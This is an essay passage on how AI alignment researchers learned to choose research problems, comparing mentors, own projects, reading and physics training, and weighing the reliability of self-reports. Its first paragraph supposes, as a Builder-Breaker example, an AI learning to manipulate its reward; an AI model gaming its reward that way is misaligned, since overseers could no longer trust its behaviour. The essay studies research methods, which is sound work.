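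Playing the Builder-Breaker game is better than picking a topic from a list, but the choice of problem then depends on the Breaker's sense of what could go wrong. A commenter objected that the game encourages people to assume one speculative danger after another until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". Suppose the Builder proposes rewarding an AI for approaching a diamond, and the Breaker replies that the AI might learn to manipulate the reward. The Builder may then work for a year on a complicated remedy. In the commenter's view, whether the AI would learn to manipulate the reward depends on details of training that people could study in today's networks.

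Demski replied that the Builder can make exactly that argument, and that researchers should return to abandoned ideas when they get stuck on the alternatives. He allowed that people may treat counterexamples as more decisive than they are, but asked why the game itself would cause that. The strict version of the rule is one likely cause. If any plausible failure is enough to reject a method, as it is for Christiano, evidence that the failure is unlikely can't reverse the rejection. Demski's version allows arguments about probability, so the objection applies less to it.

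Christiano tries to choose a problem that is useful to work on whether or not he solves it. In 2021 he estimated a 25–50% chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story. If he couldn't find one, he expected to identify simple cases where misalignment seems inevitable, and hoped to combine the failure stories into an explanation of why. This approach wouldn't help if the worst case turned out to be the wrong thing to study.

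Wentworth points to agreement among researchers. He told AXRP that he, Christiano and Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at MIRI, had come from extremely different directions and were all working on basically the same problem, how people's concepts relate to the world. That is some evidence that the problem is real, but their approaches weren't fully independent, because Wentworth had read MIRI's work for years and attended its summer programme in 2019.

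Wentworth wrote *Research Hamming Questions* to help readers practice choosing problems. It is named after the mathematician Richard Hamming, who used to ask colleagues what the important problems in their field were and why they weren't working on them. The reader spends at least two minutes on each question, using a timer, and writes down, for example, what the field can't yet measure or which activities only appear to address its main problems. But in *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* (2022), Wentworth says that most people who aren't already convinced to tackle the most important problems will have to learn it the hard way, as he did before he worked on alignment.

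ARC's later work shows how a theorist can benefit from finding a problem with a clearer test. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a researcher at ARC describes trying to estimate a neural network's average output from its weights, without relying on a sample of its behaviour. An estimator has to be at least as good as running the network on random inputs, and ARC has a more efficient algorithm for one basic kind of network. The researcher says that progress on such problems has also clarified the larger philosophical questions. ARC's plan for alignment requires using the structure that a network acquires in training, but ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of how to do this. The researcher would regard continued failure on toy examples as a huge red flag, but doesn't say how long the failure would have to last.

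## Whether earlier training in physics, mathematics or machine learning helps

Alignment is a young field, so many of its researchers first learned to judge research in other fields, including several in physics. A physicist might bring mathematical tools, a habit of building simple models and a lot of confidence, but still not know which alignment problem to work on.

### From magnets to neural networks

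Jesse Hoogland runs Timaeus, an AI safety research organisation, and has a master's degree in theoretical physics. He told Steve Hsu, a theoretical physicist who hosts the podcast Manifold, that as a student he couldn't decide between physics and AI. He chose physics because he thought it would leave more options open and give him more confidence. He thought, with what he calls "typical physicists' arrogance", that physics was the natural toolkit for studying the mind as well as magnets.

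The idea has some history behind it. Physicists describe magnets with the Ising model, in which each atom points up (+1) or down (−1) and neighbouring atoms tend to line up. Restricted Boltzmann machines, an early kind of neural network that Hoogland mentions, descend from this model. Leaving out some details, both give each arrangement of units an energy

E = −Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

where sᵢ is the state of unit i and Jᵢⱼ is the strength of its link to unit j. The probability of an arrangement is proportional to e^(−E), so two units joined by a link of strength 1 agree about 88% of the time. A physicist usually knows the links and works out which arrangements are likely. Someone training a network has examples of the arrangements they want, and adjusts the links until those become likely.

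Physics gave Hoogland mathematics that he could apply almost directly, but it doesn't seem to have given him his problem. In 2015 he read *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, and thought somebody should work on these dangers, but they seemed a long way off. After his master's degree he spent a year on a health-technology startup. He changed his mind about the timing when the first AI coding assistants appeared, and he calls the MATS programme the turning point. He names Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Christiano and Hubinger as his main influences. He had also suggested machine learning to his physics professors, so his interest in AI shaped his physics training too.

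Steven Byrnes worked as a physicist at Draper, a non-profit laboratory, from 2015 until he moved into alignment in 2021. He still calls himself a physicist, but he works on alignment mostly by thinking about neuroscience and algorithms rather than physics.

Physicists may share a way of working. The announcement of Apart Research's *AI Safety x Physics Grand Challenge*, a weekend event held in July 2025 with Timaeus and another organisation, lists skills physicists are supposed to have, including building toy models, moving between theory, experiment and simulation, and knowing when to describe a system by its parts and when to describe it on a larger scale. The organisers wanted physicists to take part, so they had a reason to describe these skills generously. They also warned that familiar approximations may fail in neural networks, and that terms such as "locality" may mean something different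 there.

### A physicist joins ARC

In *AI Chased Me from Academia* (2026), Mike Winer gives a more detailed account of changing fields. He worked at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where he had lunch with the physicist Juan Maldacena every day, and he now works at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), eregis describes visiting at Winer's invitation and says ARC had a reputation for being unusually theoretical and abstract. A physicist's tools are probably more useful there than at most AI safety organisations.

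Winer was skilled enough to start work on a mathematical problem at ARC long before he could judge whether it was worth solving. When he first visited for a week in 2023, his project was to approximate the permanent of a certain kind of random matrix. (The permanent is calculated like the determinant, but without the minus signs.) He was confused about the purpose of this work, and embarrassed himself when he tried to explain what it had to do with AI safety. Christiano could make him feel he understood, but the feeling faded once Christiano had left the room.

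Winer spent much of 2024 thinking about neural networks while employed as a physicist. He collaborated with Boris Hanin, a Princeton mathematician who applies physicists' methods to machine learning, on a paper about how networks improve with scale. Winer says he had no strategy for how this work would make anyone safer. He was trying to do something that felt a little like alignment research and still produced academic papers. He says the papers weren't received all that well in academia and are no use for alignment. But he did learn the basics of a field that mattered to ARC, where nobody had formal training in it.

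In the summer of 2025 Winer returned to ARC for ten weeks. ARC's plan still didn't make sense to him, and he half hoped to show that it wouldn't work. He wrote down what ARC would need to accomplish, guessed the chance of each step and multiplied the guesses. The result was 8.5%, which he asks readers to treat only as an order of magnitude. At first he took it as a reason to give up, but another visitor pointed out that an 8.5% chance of protecting everyone from rogue AI was a really big deal. Winer also found that his colleagues' estimates weren't much higher than his.

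He then tried to split his time between ARC and Princeton, but noticed that he was thinking about alignment while some of the best physicists in the world talked about black holes over lunch. After a semester he joined ARC full time. He says he became convinced that the plan was worth pursuing by breaking it into steps, talking to colleagues and watching the team make progress without Christiano, who was recovering from an accident. Physics may have helped him follow the plan, but he doesn't credit it with convincing him.

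Winer's tools did carry over to ARC, where he uses the replica trick, a method physicists developed for averaging over random systems. He also raises a theory of particles as a possible exception to some of ARC's conjectures. This is a good use of earlier training, because a second field gives theorists more counterexamples to learn from. Winer wrote his essay partly to recruit people to ARC, so he may overstate how well his training fits the work, but he is frank about the two years in which his skills led to little of use.

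### Should the field recruit physicists?

Wentworth (2024) is more optimistic about what physicists can do. *The Field of AI Alignment* argues that most alignment researchers choose problems because they are easy, like a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for technical governance. Bob spends the same time on debate, produces something small but tangible, and keeps his funding. If this happens often enough, the field fills with people like Bob, whether or not the problems they work on matter.

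Wentworth also thinks individuals avoid hard problems when they can't see where to start. In his experience, physicists tend to see "footholds" as soon as they understand what makes a problem hard. He thinks researchers need roughly the intelligence and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, but not the qualification, since he has only an undergraduate degree himself. In his view, a doctorate in almost any other technical field, including machine learning, doesn't usually give people comparable general skill.

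Wentworth explained in a comment that he was thinking mostly of the many applied-mathematics tools that physicists know. People usually start on a problem by noticing that it resembles one they have seen before, then borrowing the tools that worked there. If so, a researcher who knows more tools will find more problems approachable and have less reason to choose an easy one instead.

But a foothold can lead nowhere, and someone who knows many tools will also notice many misleading resemblances. Wentworth's main example is ILIAD, a theory conference where he says many people were making progress. People who choose to attend such a conference are unlikely to flinch from theory. He also doesn't follow any of their ideas through to a solved problem.

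In the essay, he also reverses part of the view behind his 2021 apprenticeship, that training researchers was more promising than searching for them. By 2024 he had tried training people "to some extent" and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. His account of his own attempts is believable, but he doesn't describe giving physicists and others the same training and comparing the results.

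One later reviewer of the essay wrote that most of it sounded like someone who prefers physics-style approaches complaining that the average alignment researcher has different taste. The reviewer also thought that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is a sensible preference for tractable problems, and that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS trainees. Another reviewer found his description of flinching insightful, but thought people could also do great work by following well-developed curiosity. The first reviewer's objection about taste is the hardest to answer, because physicists have good taste in alignment problems only if the problems they find approachable are important, and the two sides disagree about whether they are.

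Shlegeris, who studied a lot of natural science because he enjoyed it, is less sure that it was worth the time. In the comments on *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, he says he finds scientific analogies very useful, even though his research is basically computer science and applied mathematics. But he guesses that he would have gained more per hour by studying those two subjects directly. When he tells Christiano about an analogy from science, Christiano almost always already knows the underlying fact from computer science or applied mathematics. Shlegeris also recalls Nate Soares, who has learned a lot of physics, saying that it hadn't been that helpful for his research, but doesn't specify which research Soares meant.

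Shlegeris and Wentworth disagree less than they seem to. If physicists do well because they know a lot of applied mathematics, a student could learn the mathematics without the physics. Physics courses might still be a good way to learn it, since students practise using the same few tools on very different problems. Shlegeris advises young people to favour subjects relevant to their goals, but to spend some time on science if it excites them more, because people learn much more efficiently when they are interested. He also thinks it sometimes helps that he draws analogies from a different source than his colleagues do.

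### When old habits mislead

Nanda warns that research taste from other fields often translates poorly or comes with counterproductive habits. He says this in passing and gives no example, but his account of taste suggests why it might be true. He divides taste into four ingredients: intuition, knowledge of the subject's concepts, a strategic picture of which problems matter, and conviction.

Intuition comes from seeing many research decisions turn out well or badly, and a physicist has mostly seen decisions about physics. Conceptual knowledge is also specific to the subject. In interpretability, it includes knowing how transformers (the networks behind most language models) work and which experimental methods suit which questions. Conviction can carry over, because someone who has succeeded in a difficult field may start with plenty of it. The confidence that Hoogland valued in physics could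 therefore help a newcomer persist, but it could also keep them from noticing that their old intuitions no longer work.

This fits with Nanda's view that good judgement is a fairly general skill, because he thinks it carries over from one task to another partly through knowledge of the subject. Someone who gets better at designing interpretability experiments may also get better at choosing interpretability problems. Having only designed experiments on magnets would probably help much less with that choice.

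### Years of Bayesian machine learning

Researchers can also bring bad taste in problems from machine learning itself. Garriga-Alonso was a fairly good programmer and at first wanted to do empirical work, but he went into Bayesian machine learning because its difficult mathematics attracted him. Ordinary training looks for one good set of network weights, while a Bayesian method gives every possible set a probability, raises the probability of those that fit the data, and averages their predictions.

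In *Two rules for good research taste*, he says that the field keeps attracting people mainly because of philosophical arguments that Bayesian reasoning is optimal, and mistaken beliefs about how well it works. One such argument imagines someone who thinks there is a 60% chance of rain and also a 60% chance of no rain. They should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. They would then spend $1.20 and get back only $1. Anyone whose beliefs follow the rules of probability avoids this trap. But the argument doesn't show that a Bayesian neural network will predict better than an ordinary one, especially since nobody can do the Bayesian calculation exactly for a large network.

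Garriga-Alonso eventually knew Bayesian deep learning so well that nothing in it surprised him. He could combine old methods into new ones, and he has a draft paper on one that he says is much faster and more precise than the usual approach to a narrow task. He became good at research in the field before he understood that the field was a poor choice. He now considers the evidence that Bayesian deep learning beats ordinary deep learning to be thin. He has seen a small advantage from averaging many Bayesian versions of a model saved during training, but can't find a published result to cite.

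His first rule, to distrust heavily mathematical work without impressive results, also covers attempts to combine neural networks with symbolic logic. He makes an exception for Bayesian statistical models whose structure reflects the problem, because those work. He also suspects that some theories need complicated mathematics only because people developed them when computing power was scarce, a reason that doesn't apply to modern theories.

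The second rule is to distrust anything that appears only at infinity, not at very large finite numbers. For example, a common Bayesian method draws random samples one after another, and a theorem guarantees that their average will approach the right answer as the number of samples grows without limit. But a researcher can draw only finitely many samples, and for a neural network has no reliable way to check whether those are enough.

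This rule is especially relevant to physicists, because infinite limits usually work well in physics. Random fluctuations in a system of N independent parts are typically about 1/√N of the total. For a box of gas with 10²³ molecules, that is about three parts in a trillion, so treating the number as infinite causes almost no error. For a network layer with 10,000 units, it is 1%. Worse, in the simplest theory of infinitely wide networks, the features a network uses barely change during training, although learning features is much of what real networks do. Garriga-Alonso thinks such theories probably miss something important, but he concedes that one of them, which he calls the most successful theory of deep learning, led to a useful recipe for scaling up networks.

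He advises building on technology that already works unless strong results or a good intuition favour a new approach. He learned this from one field, though, and now applies it to several others. Taste formed by failure can also transfer badly. For example, a researcher who wasted years on one kind of mathematics may dismiss the next too quickly.

### Singular learning theory as a test

Singular learning theory is a good test of Garriga-Alonso's rules because it is a mathematical theory of Bayesian learning that Timaeus applies to AI safety. He says it "tastes really badly" to him, but he is somewhat reassured that the people running Timaeus are wary of being drawn in by the mathematics for its own sake.

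The theory starts from the fact that many different settings of a network's weights can work equally well. Suppose a tiny network has two weights, a and b, and multiplies its input by ab, while the right output is always 0. The network is perfect whenever either weight is 0, so its best settings form a cross. Its error, (ab)², can be compared with a simpler one, a² + b², which has a single best point at the bottom of a bowl. If both weights lie between −1 and 1, the area of settings with an acceptably small error is:

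| Largest acceptable error | Area for the bowl | Area for the cross |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.031 | 1.32 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00031 | 0.22 |

Making the standard 100 times stricter shrinks the bowl's area by a factor of 100, but the cross's by only about six. Singular learning theory uses this rate to measure a model's effective complexity. Both examples have two weights, but the cross behaves like a simpler model. Among models that fit equally well, a Bayesian learner with enough data gives more probability to simpler ones.

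The exact results hold in the limit of infinite data, which is where Garriga-Alonso's second rule applies. Suppose the cross isn't perfectly flat, and the true error is (ab)² + (a² + b²)/1,000,000. The areas in the table would hardly change, but under an extremely strict standard only the settings near the centre would pass, as with a bowl. The infinite limit would then match the result for a bowl, though nobody with a realistic amount of data would see it.

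Like Garriga-Alonso, Dmitry Vaintrob, who spoke at the event for physicists, writes in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that researchers shouldn't assume by default that the theory's conditions hold. He asks for which learning problems, and at what scales, a simplified error function with the right kind of flat regions describes learning well enough. Bayesian learning is very hard to study in realistic networks, but he thinks there are enough examples to start.

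This is a reasonable answer to the second rule, because it replaces the infinite limit with a question researchers can test at finite scales. It doesn't satisfy the first rule, which requires impressive results before anyone spends years on the mathematics. Timaeus wants to use the theory to build tools for interpreting and evaluating networks, so it could satisfy Garriga-Alonso by building one that does something useful better than simple methods do.

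### Olah without a degree

Olah is the clearest evidence that a researcher can do without formal training in any of these subjects. He told 80,000 Hours that he first left university to attend the trial of an acquaintance whom police had wrongly accused of making bombs, not because he had concluded that a degree was useless. The Thiel Fellowship then gave him a reason not to go back.

Olah did have some training, however. Nielsen, who taught him for six months or more, had worked in theoretical physics, so Olah may have picked up some of a physicist's habits from him, though Olah doesn't say so. Olah is also unusual. Of the people he saw thrive on the fellowship, some had undergraduate degrees before they turned 20, and many had completed large projects on their own. His success shows that a degree isn't necessary, but one might still help most people.

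Olah credits his early contributions to combining machine learning with drawing. He wasn't exceptional at either, but for a while he may have been the best in the world at doing both, so he could explain complicated ideas with illustrations that few others could have made. As with Wentworth's physicists, his skills affected which problems he could approach, but Olah adds that choosing which skills to combine takes taste.

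He also doubts that all the years of study in a field like mathematics are necessary. He thinks reaching the research frontier takes longer than it should partly because of poor explanations and bad notation, and that better ones would shorten the time. If he is right, the technical study Wentworth asks for could take less time.

Most of these researchers are describing different parts of taste. Wentworth means the ability to see how to approach a hard problem, which depends heavily on tools, while Nanda means judgement that comes from experience in a particular subject. A physicist could easily start alignment research with that ability but without that judgement, as Winer seems to have done in 2023.

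Wentworth and Garriga-Alonso disagree about how to judge a mathematical approach that looks promising but has few results. Wentworth is encouraged when capable people see a way forward, whereas Garriga-Alonso remembers seeing one himself and spending years on it. ARC's work is hard to judge on either view. It requires a lot of mathematics, and Winer gave it less than a one-in-ten chance of succeeding, but it has already passed a clear test on one basic kind of network. A similar success on a trained network would be much stronger evidence that the physicists at ARC chose their problem well.

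## How the accounts compare

Eleven alignment researchers have published enough about how they choose problems to allow a comparison across all four influences. The table leaves out Winer and Hoogland, who mostly explain why they moved from physics, and Schulman, who writes about machine learning in general. It uses these codes:

- "Credited" means the researcher says the influence improved their own judgement.
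- "Recommended" means they advise other people to use it.
- "Blamed" means they say it misled a researcher or taught them little. "(Others)" means they describe this happening only to other people.
- A dash means they don't mention it as an influence on taste.

For theorists, "own projects" includes working through examples and counterexamples.

| Researcher | Work described | Mentors | Own projects | Reading | Earlier training |
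| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olah | interpretability | credited, recommended, blamed (others) | recommended | recommended | – |
| Nanda | interpretability | credited, recommended | credited, recommended | recommended | blamed (others) |
| Chan | machine-learning experiments | – | credited, recommended | blamed | – |
| Perez | oversight experiments | recommended | recommended | recommended in some cases | – |
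| Garriga-Alonso | machine learning | blamed | credited | – | blamed |
| Christiano | oversight theory | – | credited, blamed | – | – |
| Xu | oversight theory | credited | credited, recommended | – | – |
| Turner | theory of power-seeking and impact | blamed | blamed | credited, blamed | – |
| Wentworth | agent foundations | recommended | credited, recommended | recommended | credited, recommended |
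| Oesterheld | decision theory | – | credited | – | – |
| Kwa | agent foundations | credited, blamed | blamed | – | – |

### Olah's row, cell by cell

Olah's account received all three codes for mentors. He credits his months under Nielsen with helping him mature as a researcher, recommends that others have a mentor rate their ideas, and describes students who produce worse ideas because they want to please an advisor. The "credited" code is slightly generous, since maturing as a researcher includes technique as well as taste.

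The cell for Olah's own projects was harder to fill in. In *Research Taste Exercises*, he warns against trying to pick the perfect problem before getting any practical experience. He clearly recommends that newcomers either help with someone else's project, which teaches them a lot without tying them to the topic, or do a short one of their own. He also told 80,000 Hours that many of the things he tried early on didn't work very well, and that after a few years at Google he had a much stronger vision for interpretability. Another reader might code this as "credited", but Olah doesn't say that the failures led to the vision, so the cell has only "recommended".

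Olah recommends reading the history of science, but doesn't say that it improved his own taste. When Wiblin asked whether Olah's long internship at Google had replaced formal training, Olah said he had learned a lot there, and also from Nielsen and from self-study. They were discussing what he needed to know to get hired, so his answer is probably more about knowledge and technique than about choosing problems.

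The last cell has a dash because he doesn't credit any subject he studied before machine learning. The theoretical knowledge he considers a precondition for taste is knowledge of the field a researcher is working in.

A dash is weak evidence that an influence was absent. Olah mentioned self-study only because Wiblin asked, and most of the others wrote without an interviewer to ask what they had left out. Nanda studied at Cambridge, which may well have affected how he judges problems, but he doesn't discuss it. Perez recommends close mentorship in his tips but doesn't describe his own mentors.

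The four columns also leave out colleagues of roughly equal standing. Chan says good collaborators helped him ground his ideas more than anything else did, because he finds it much harder to think of obvious tests for his own ideas than for other people's. Perez learned from criticism by researchers at Redwood, Oesterheld arrived at surrogate goals while talking to Baumann, and Turner changed direction after Pope brought him a new approach. At least four researchers therefore credit colleagues, as many as credit mentors.

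### Experimenters and theorists

All eleven researchers in the table discuss their own projects, and seven of them, three of the five experimenters and four of the six theorists, credit those projects with teaching them to choose problems. The experimenters did not do so more often, even though they get results overnight and the theorists study systems that don't exist yet.

This is probably because theorists use worked examples in place of experiments. In *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*, Xu describes theory in almost the same terms as empirical work, though he says it is harder because good real-world feedback is scarce. Each step takes him a day or two, which isn't much longer than Perez's overnight experiments.

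The groups differ more on reading. Three of the five experimenters recommend it, but only one of the six theorists does, possibly because experimenters have more to read. Perez writes in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* that reading papers is generally not very important compared with running experiments. He makes exceptions for starting a new project, for a very relevant paper that comes out during one, and for areas with a lot of relevant earlier work, such as adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them). Parts of agent foundations have little comparable literature.

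The difference could also come from the kind of text each group wrote. All five experimenters wrote mainly advice, while Turner, Kwa and Oesterheld mostly described what had happened to them, and people giving advice will recommend more things. Chance could also explain the difference. If field made no difference to who recommends reading, experimenters would still make at least three of the four recommendations about 20% of the time.

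The groups are so small that only a very large difference between them would be informative. If four of the five experimenters but only one of the six theorists credited some influence, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in that direction, about 7% of the time. The table has too few people to compare interpretability, oversight and agent foundations separately. It includes two interpretability researchers, one of whom trained the other, and only Perez describes oversight experiments.

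The sample is also too small to tell whether earlier training matters more to theorists. Eight of the eleven don't mention it, and only Wentworth credits it. Opinions of mentors are mixed in both groups, with two experimenters and two theorists crediting them. Only Turner credits reading, specifically a work of fiction.

### Who learned from whom

The eleven researchers' accounts are not independent. Nielsen influenced Olah, who influenced Nanda, and Christiano influenced Xu. Many of the eleven have also read, interviewed or supervised one another.

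In *Two rules for good research taste*, Garriga-Alonso says he learned the term "research taste" from Olah's essay. The earliest use he could quickly find was a 2009 note by Dah Ming Chiu. Turner once announced a student discussion at Oregon State University about how to develop research taste. The reading was Olah's essay and a post by Nielsen, Olah's former teacher.

The LessWrong page on research taste includes a guide to research skill by L Rudolf L, which recommends asking a mentor to rate ideas. Olah and Nanda also value a mentor's feedback, but the three accounts are not independent. L Rudolf L interviewed Nanda for the guide, trained under the AI safety researcher Owain Evans before finishing it, and refers readers to Olah's exercises. L Rudolf L, Chan and Perez also all cite the same blog post, *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, for the strategy of reducing uncertainty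 as fast as possible.

Other links connect experimental and theoretical researchers. Filan (2023) mentions in his interview with Nanda that Nanda was once his intern. Filan also advised Turner to put together an end-to-end picture of alignment, and he interviewed Wentworth. Wentworth thinks new researchers cling to poor ideas because they feel good ones are scarce, and Chan uses this idea to explain why he spent a month on tree-shaped networks.

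A simple formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose that n accounts are equally reliable and that the errors in any two have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. The average of the accounts is then as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent accounts. With a correlation of 0.1, eleven accounts are worth 5.5 independent ones. With 0.3 they are worth about 2.8, and with 0.5 only 1.8. Nobody has measured the correlation among alignment researchers, but 0.3 doesn't seem far-fetched for people who share teachers and reading lists.

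At that correlation, eleven more accounts from the same circle would raise the total only from 2.8 to 3.0, while one equally reliable account from someone with no ties to the group would raise it to 3.8. The easiest way to improve the evidence is therefore to ask researchers elsewhere, such as chemists or historians who have never read Olah.

The correlation between accounts will also vary with the question. Garriga-Alonso got a term from Olah, but his opinions about taste come from his own years in Bayesian machine learning. Nanda's views on mentoring owe much more to Olah, although he now also has evidence from the people he has mentored. When closely connected people disagree, their disagreement is harder to dismiss as a difference in what they have read.

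Some of the researchers' disagreements arise because they are writing for different readers. Perez's low opinion of reading, for example, is mostly compatible with Nanda's advice to newcomers to start small projects early. Three other disagreements would probably remain even if they were all advising the same person.

### Is a mentor's judgement good enough to learn from?

Perez calls close mentorship "maybe the fastest path to become an expert in a domain". He thinks the mentee should mainly try to build a strong mental model of what the mentor would say, and Nanda's exercises are meant to build the same kind of model. Szegedy and Gorbunov think young researchers should largely avoid doing this. Garriga-Alonso felt that the senior people around him had kept quiet about his field's problems.

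Two people had a similar argument in *What's the causal effect of a PhD*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. One thought that whether a PhD improves research taste depends entirely on the advisor's taste and availability. They put the chance of improvement at about 70% if the advisor is good on both counts, and about 20% if nothing is known about the advisor. If a good advisor is the only route to better taste, these guesses imply that about 29% of students have one (0.2 divided by 0.7).

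The other put both chances at about 95%, at least for students at Berkeley and if any improvement counts. They said PhD students also get feedback from one another, and can try many ideas quickly and learn from the results. They were more sceptical that students pick up taste by reading many papers. Neither had data, and the second used a lower bar for improvement, but the two clearly disagreed about how much depends on the advisor.

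A mentoring programme could find out how accurate its mentors are by having them predict, before work starts, which projects will succeed. Trainees would also have to carry out some of the ideas that mentors rated poorly, because otherwise nobody would learn how often the mentors were wrong to reject an idea.

If good and bad ideas are equally common, it would take about 150 finished projects to have an 80% chance of telling a mentor who judges ideas correctly 60% of the time from one who is guessing, at the usual 5% significance threshold. Nanda supervises about eight MATS projects a year, so he would need about 19 years. A large programme could do this much faster by pooling its mentors' projects, but it would learn only how good the mentors are on average. For mentors who are right 70% of the time, about 40 projects would be enough.

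Accurate mentors could still be poor teachers. To test that, the programme could randomly assign half its trainees to regular rating sessions and let the rest spend the same hours on their own projects. A year after the mentoring ended, judges who didn't know the group assignments would assess the problems each trainee had chosen since.

### Does quick feedback teach the right lesson?

Perez tells junior researchers that every experiment is a win if they learn something from it. One commenter on his tips agreed that speed is valuable but was less optimistic about learning from failure, arguing that failing to get one idea to work in deep learning teaches a researcher little that applies elsewhere. The commenter would test many different approaches quickly, hoping to find one deep insight that applies more widely.

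Perez replied that research on language models offers so much easy work that people should rarely be stuck for long. In Perez's view, being stuck usually means that they have already done the easy work on that problem and should look elsewhere, unless they really need to solve it. This is close to the behaviour that Wentworth complains about in *The Field of AI Alignment*. If everyone leaves a problem when progress slows, nobody works on the hard problems, however important they are.

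Nanda's proxy tasks are a compromise between these two views. In *How I think about my research process*, he limits his advice mainly to empirical science with short feedback loops, so he isn't telling agent-foundations researchers to work this way.

The commenter who cited Darwin against Xu's advice had two more historical arguments for patience. Darwin spent five years travelling on the *Beagle* without knowing that it would lead him to natural selection, and Faraday did much of his work on electricity because it seemed interesting. The Faraday example is weaker, because he could change an experiment and immediately see what happened. He often had no fixed goal, so his example counts against planning every project backwards from a goal, but not against fast experiments.

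Two suggestions in Olah's essay would reduce the conflict. Andy Matuschak, who writes about research methods, warns against carrying out an idea as soon as it looks workable, because waiting often produces a deeper version. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, looks for a small problem that contains the main obstacle of a big one, even if solving it won't sound impressive. Barak's method can give fast feedback on a hard problem if the researcher has correctly identified the obstacle.

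Testing these accounts would require a record of projects that includes the abandoned ones. Researchers would write down how each project was going after a month, and people from rival schools would judge its importance five or ten years later. If early success predicts importance, researchers can learn something useful about problem selection from quick feedback. Wentworth's view implies that early success would be a poor predictor, and that a large share of the important results would come from people who kept going through months with nothing to show. A fair test would also have to include those who kept going and never found anything.

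### Does taste transfer between fields?

Wentworth would recruit physicists. Nanda, however, expects research taste from other fields to transfer poorly, and Shlegeris doubts that natural science was the best use of his study time.

Olah tells a story that supports Wentworth's view, though he heard it from Nielsen and warns that he may have it slightly wrong. Most physicists used the same tools from complex analysis on difficult integrals. Richard Feynman didn't know those tools very well but had unusual ones of his own, so he could solve problems that his colleagues had failed to solve. Olah's point is that Feynman's tools helped because they were different from the ones everybody else had already tried, not because they were better. This is a good reason for a field to recruit people with varied training, but it doesn't show that they will know which of the field's problems to work on.

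In a comment on Wentworth's essay, someone involved in selecting participants for the ML4Good bootcamps predicted that a room of skilled physicists wouldn't produce good alignment work. They reported little correlation between high IQ and the quality of people's work in the long term. This is based on experience with trainees, but those trainees were probably all fairly able, which would make any correlation look weaker than it is. It also concerns intelligence, whereas Wentworth was thinking largely of the tools physicists know.

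A better test would separate tools from judgement. Physicists, machine-learning researchers and equally able graduates of other subjects would read the same old alignment proposals, with the outcomes hidden, and rank them by how much they expected each to achieve. They would also work on a few technical problems that someone else had chosen. If only tools transfer, the physicists should do well on the technical problems but rank the proposals no better than the graduates of other subjects. If judgement transfers too, the physicists should also rank the proposals better, before they have spent any time in the field.

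## How far such self-reports can be trusted

Until somebody runs tests like these, most of the evidence about how alignment researchers learned taste will be self-reports. Psychologists have studied this kind of evidence for decades, often in experiments where they know what influenced people because they arranged it. They have found that even honest people make several kinds of mistake in such reports.

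### Noticing what helped

In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from the ceiling of a room full of poles, pliers and extension cords, and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. People easily found three solutions, such as lengthening a cord, but Maier kept asking for another. When they got stuck, he walked past and casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord, swung it like a pendulum and caught it while holding the other.

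When Maier asked people how they had thought of swinging the cord like a pendulum, they said things like "It just dawned on me." A psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned Maier's hint, which was to set a cord swinging. Maier had first shown some people a useless hint, twirling a weight on a cord. All of them said the useless hint had helped and the real one hadn't.

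Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, used this experiment and many others to argue that people have little or no direct access to the causes of their judgements. In their view, people explaining a judgement mostly work out which causes sound plausible, though they feel as if they are remembering.

A mentor's passing remark can work like the hint in Maier's experiment. A trainee might act on the remark and remember the idea as their own, or credit a memorable lecture that made no difference. Oesterheld admits he has trouble saying what led him to one of his main ideas.

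In another experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, women read a long application for a job as a crisis counsellor. The experimenters varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated her and then estimated how much each detail had affected each rating. Their estimates correlated 0.94 with the real effects for intelligence, but −0.31 for how much they liked her, 0.14 for how sympathetic she seemed and 0.11 for how flexible she seemed.

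People who hadn't seen the application guessed how such details would affect their own ratings. Their guesses were about as accurate as the readers' reports and contained much the same mistakes. So even the readers' accurate reports about intelligence could have come from common knowledge about what makes someone look clever.

This is a problem for accounts of research taste, because almost anybody would expect mentors, failures, reading and a physics degree to shape a researcher. One easy test would be to show outsiders a researcher's CV and ask them what taught that person to choose problems. If their guesses matched the researcher's own account, the account might still be right, but the researcher's memory would have added little to it. Nisbett and Wilson also expect people to look for large causes of large effects, as when insomniacs blame stress and overlook an overheated room. Researchers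 may similarly credit a great teacher and overlook the influence of the person who sat next to them.

### Asking at the right time

Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* that many of these errors come from how and when experimenters ask. People can say what they are thinking about while they are thinking about it. Soon afterwards they may have forgotten it, and if they are then asked for their reasons, they have to infer an answer. Ericsson and Simon point out that in Maier's experiment, the only people who failed to mention the hint were those who said the solution had come in a single step.

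They also cite a 1937 study in which people thought aloud while solving block puzzles. Some reported sudden insights, but the experimenter could always find the steps leading up to those insights in what they had said. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that people who spoke during a decision generally gave more detail, and more useful detail, than people who described it afterwards.

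Alignment researchers mostly wrote their accounts months or years after the events. Nisbett and Wilson also think delay makes reports worse, because people forget the details and rely on stereotyped explanations. Both sides of the dispute would therefore be wary of a researcher's explanation of a choice made five years ago.

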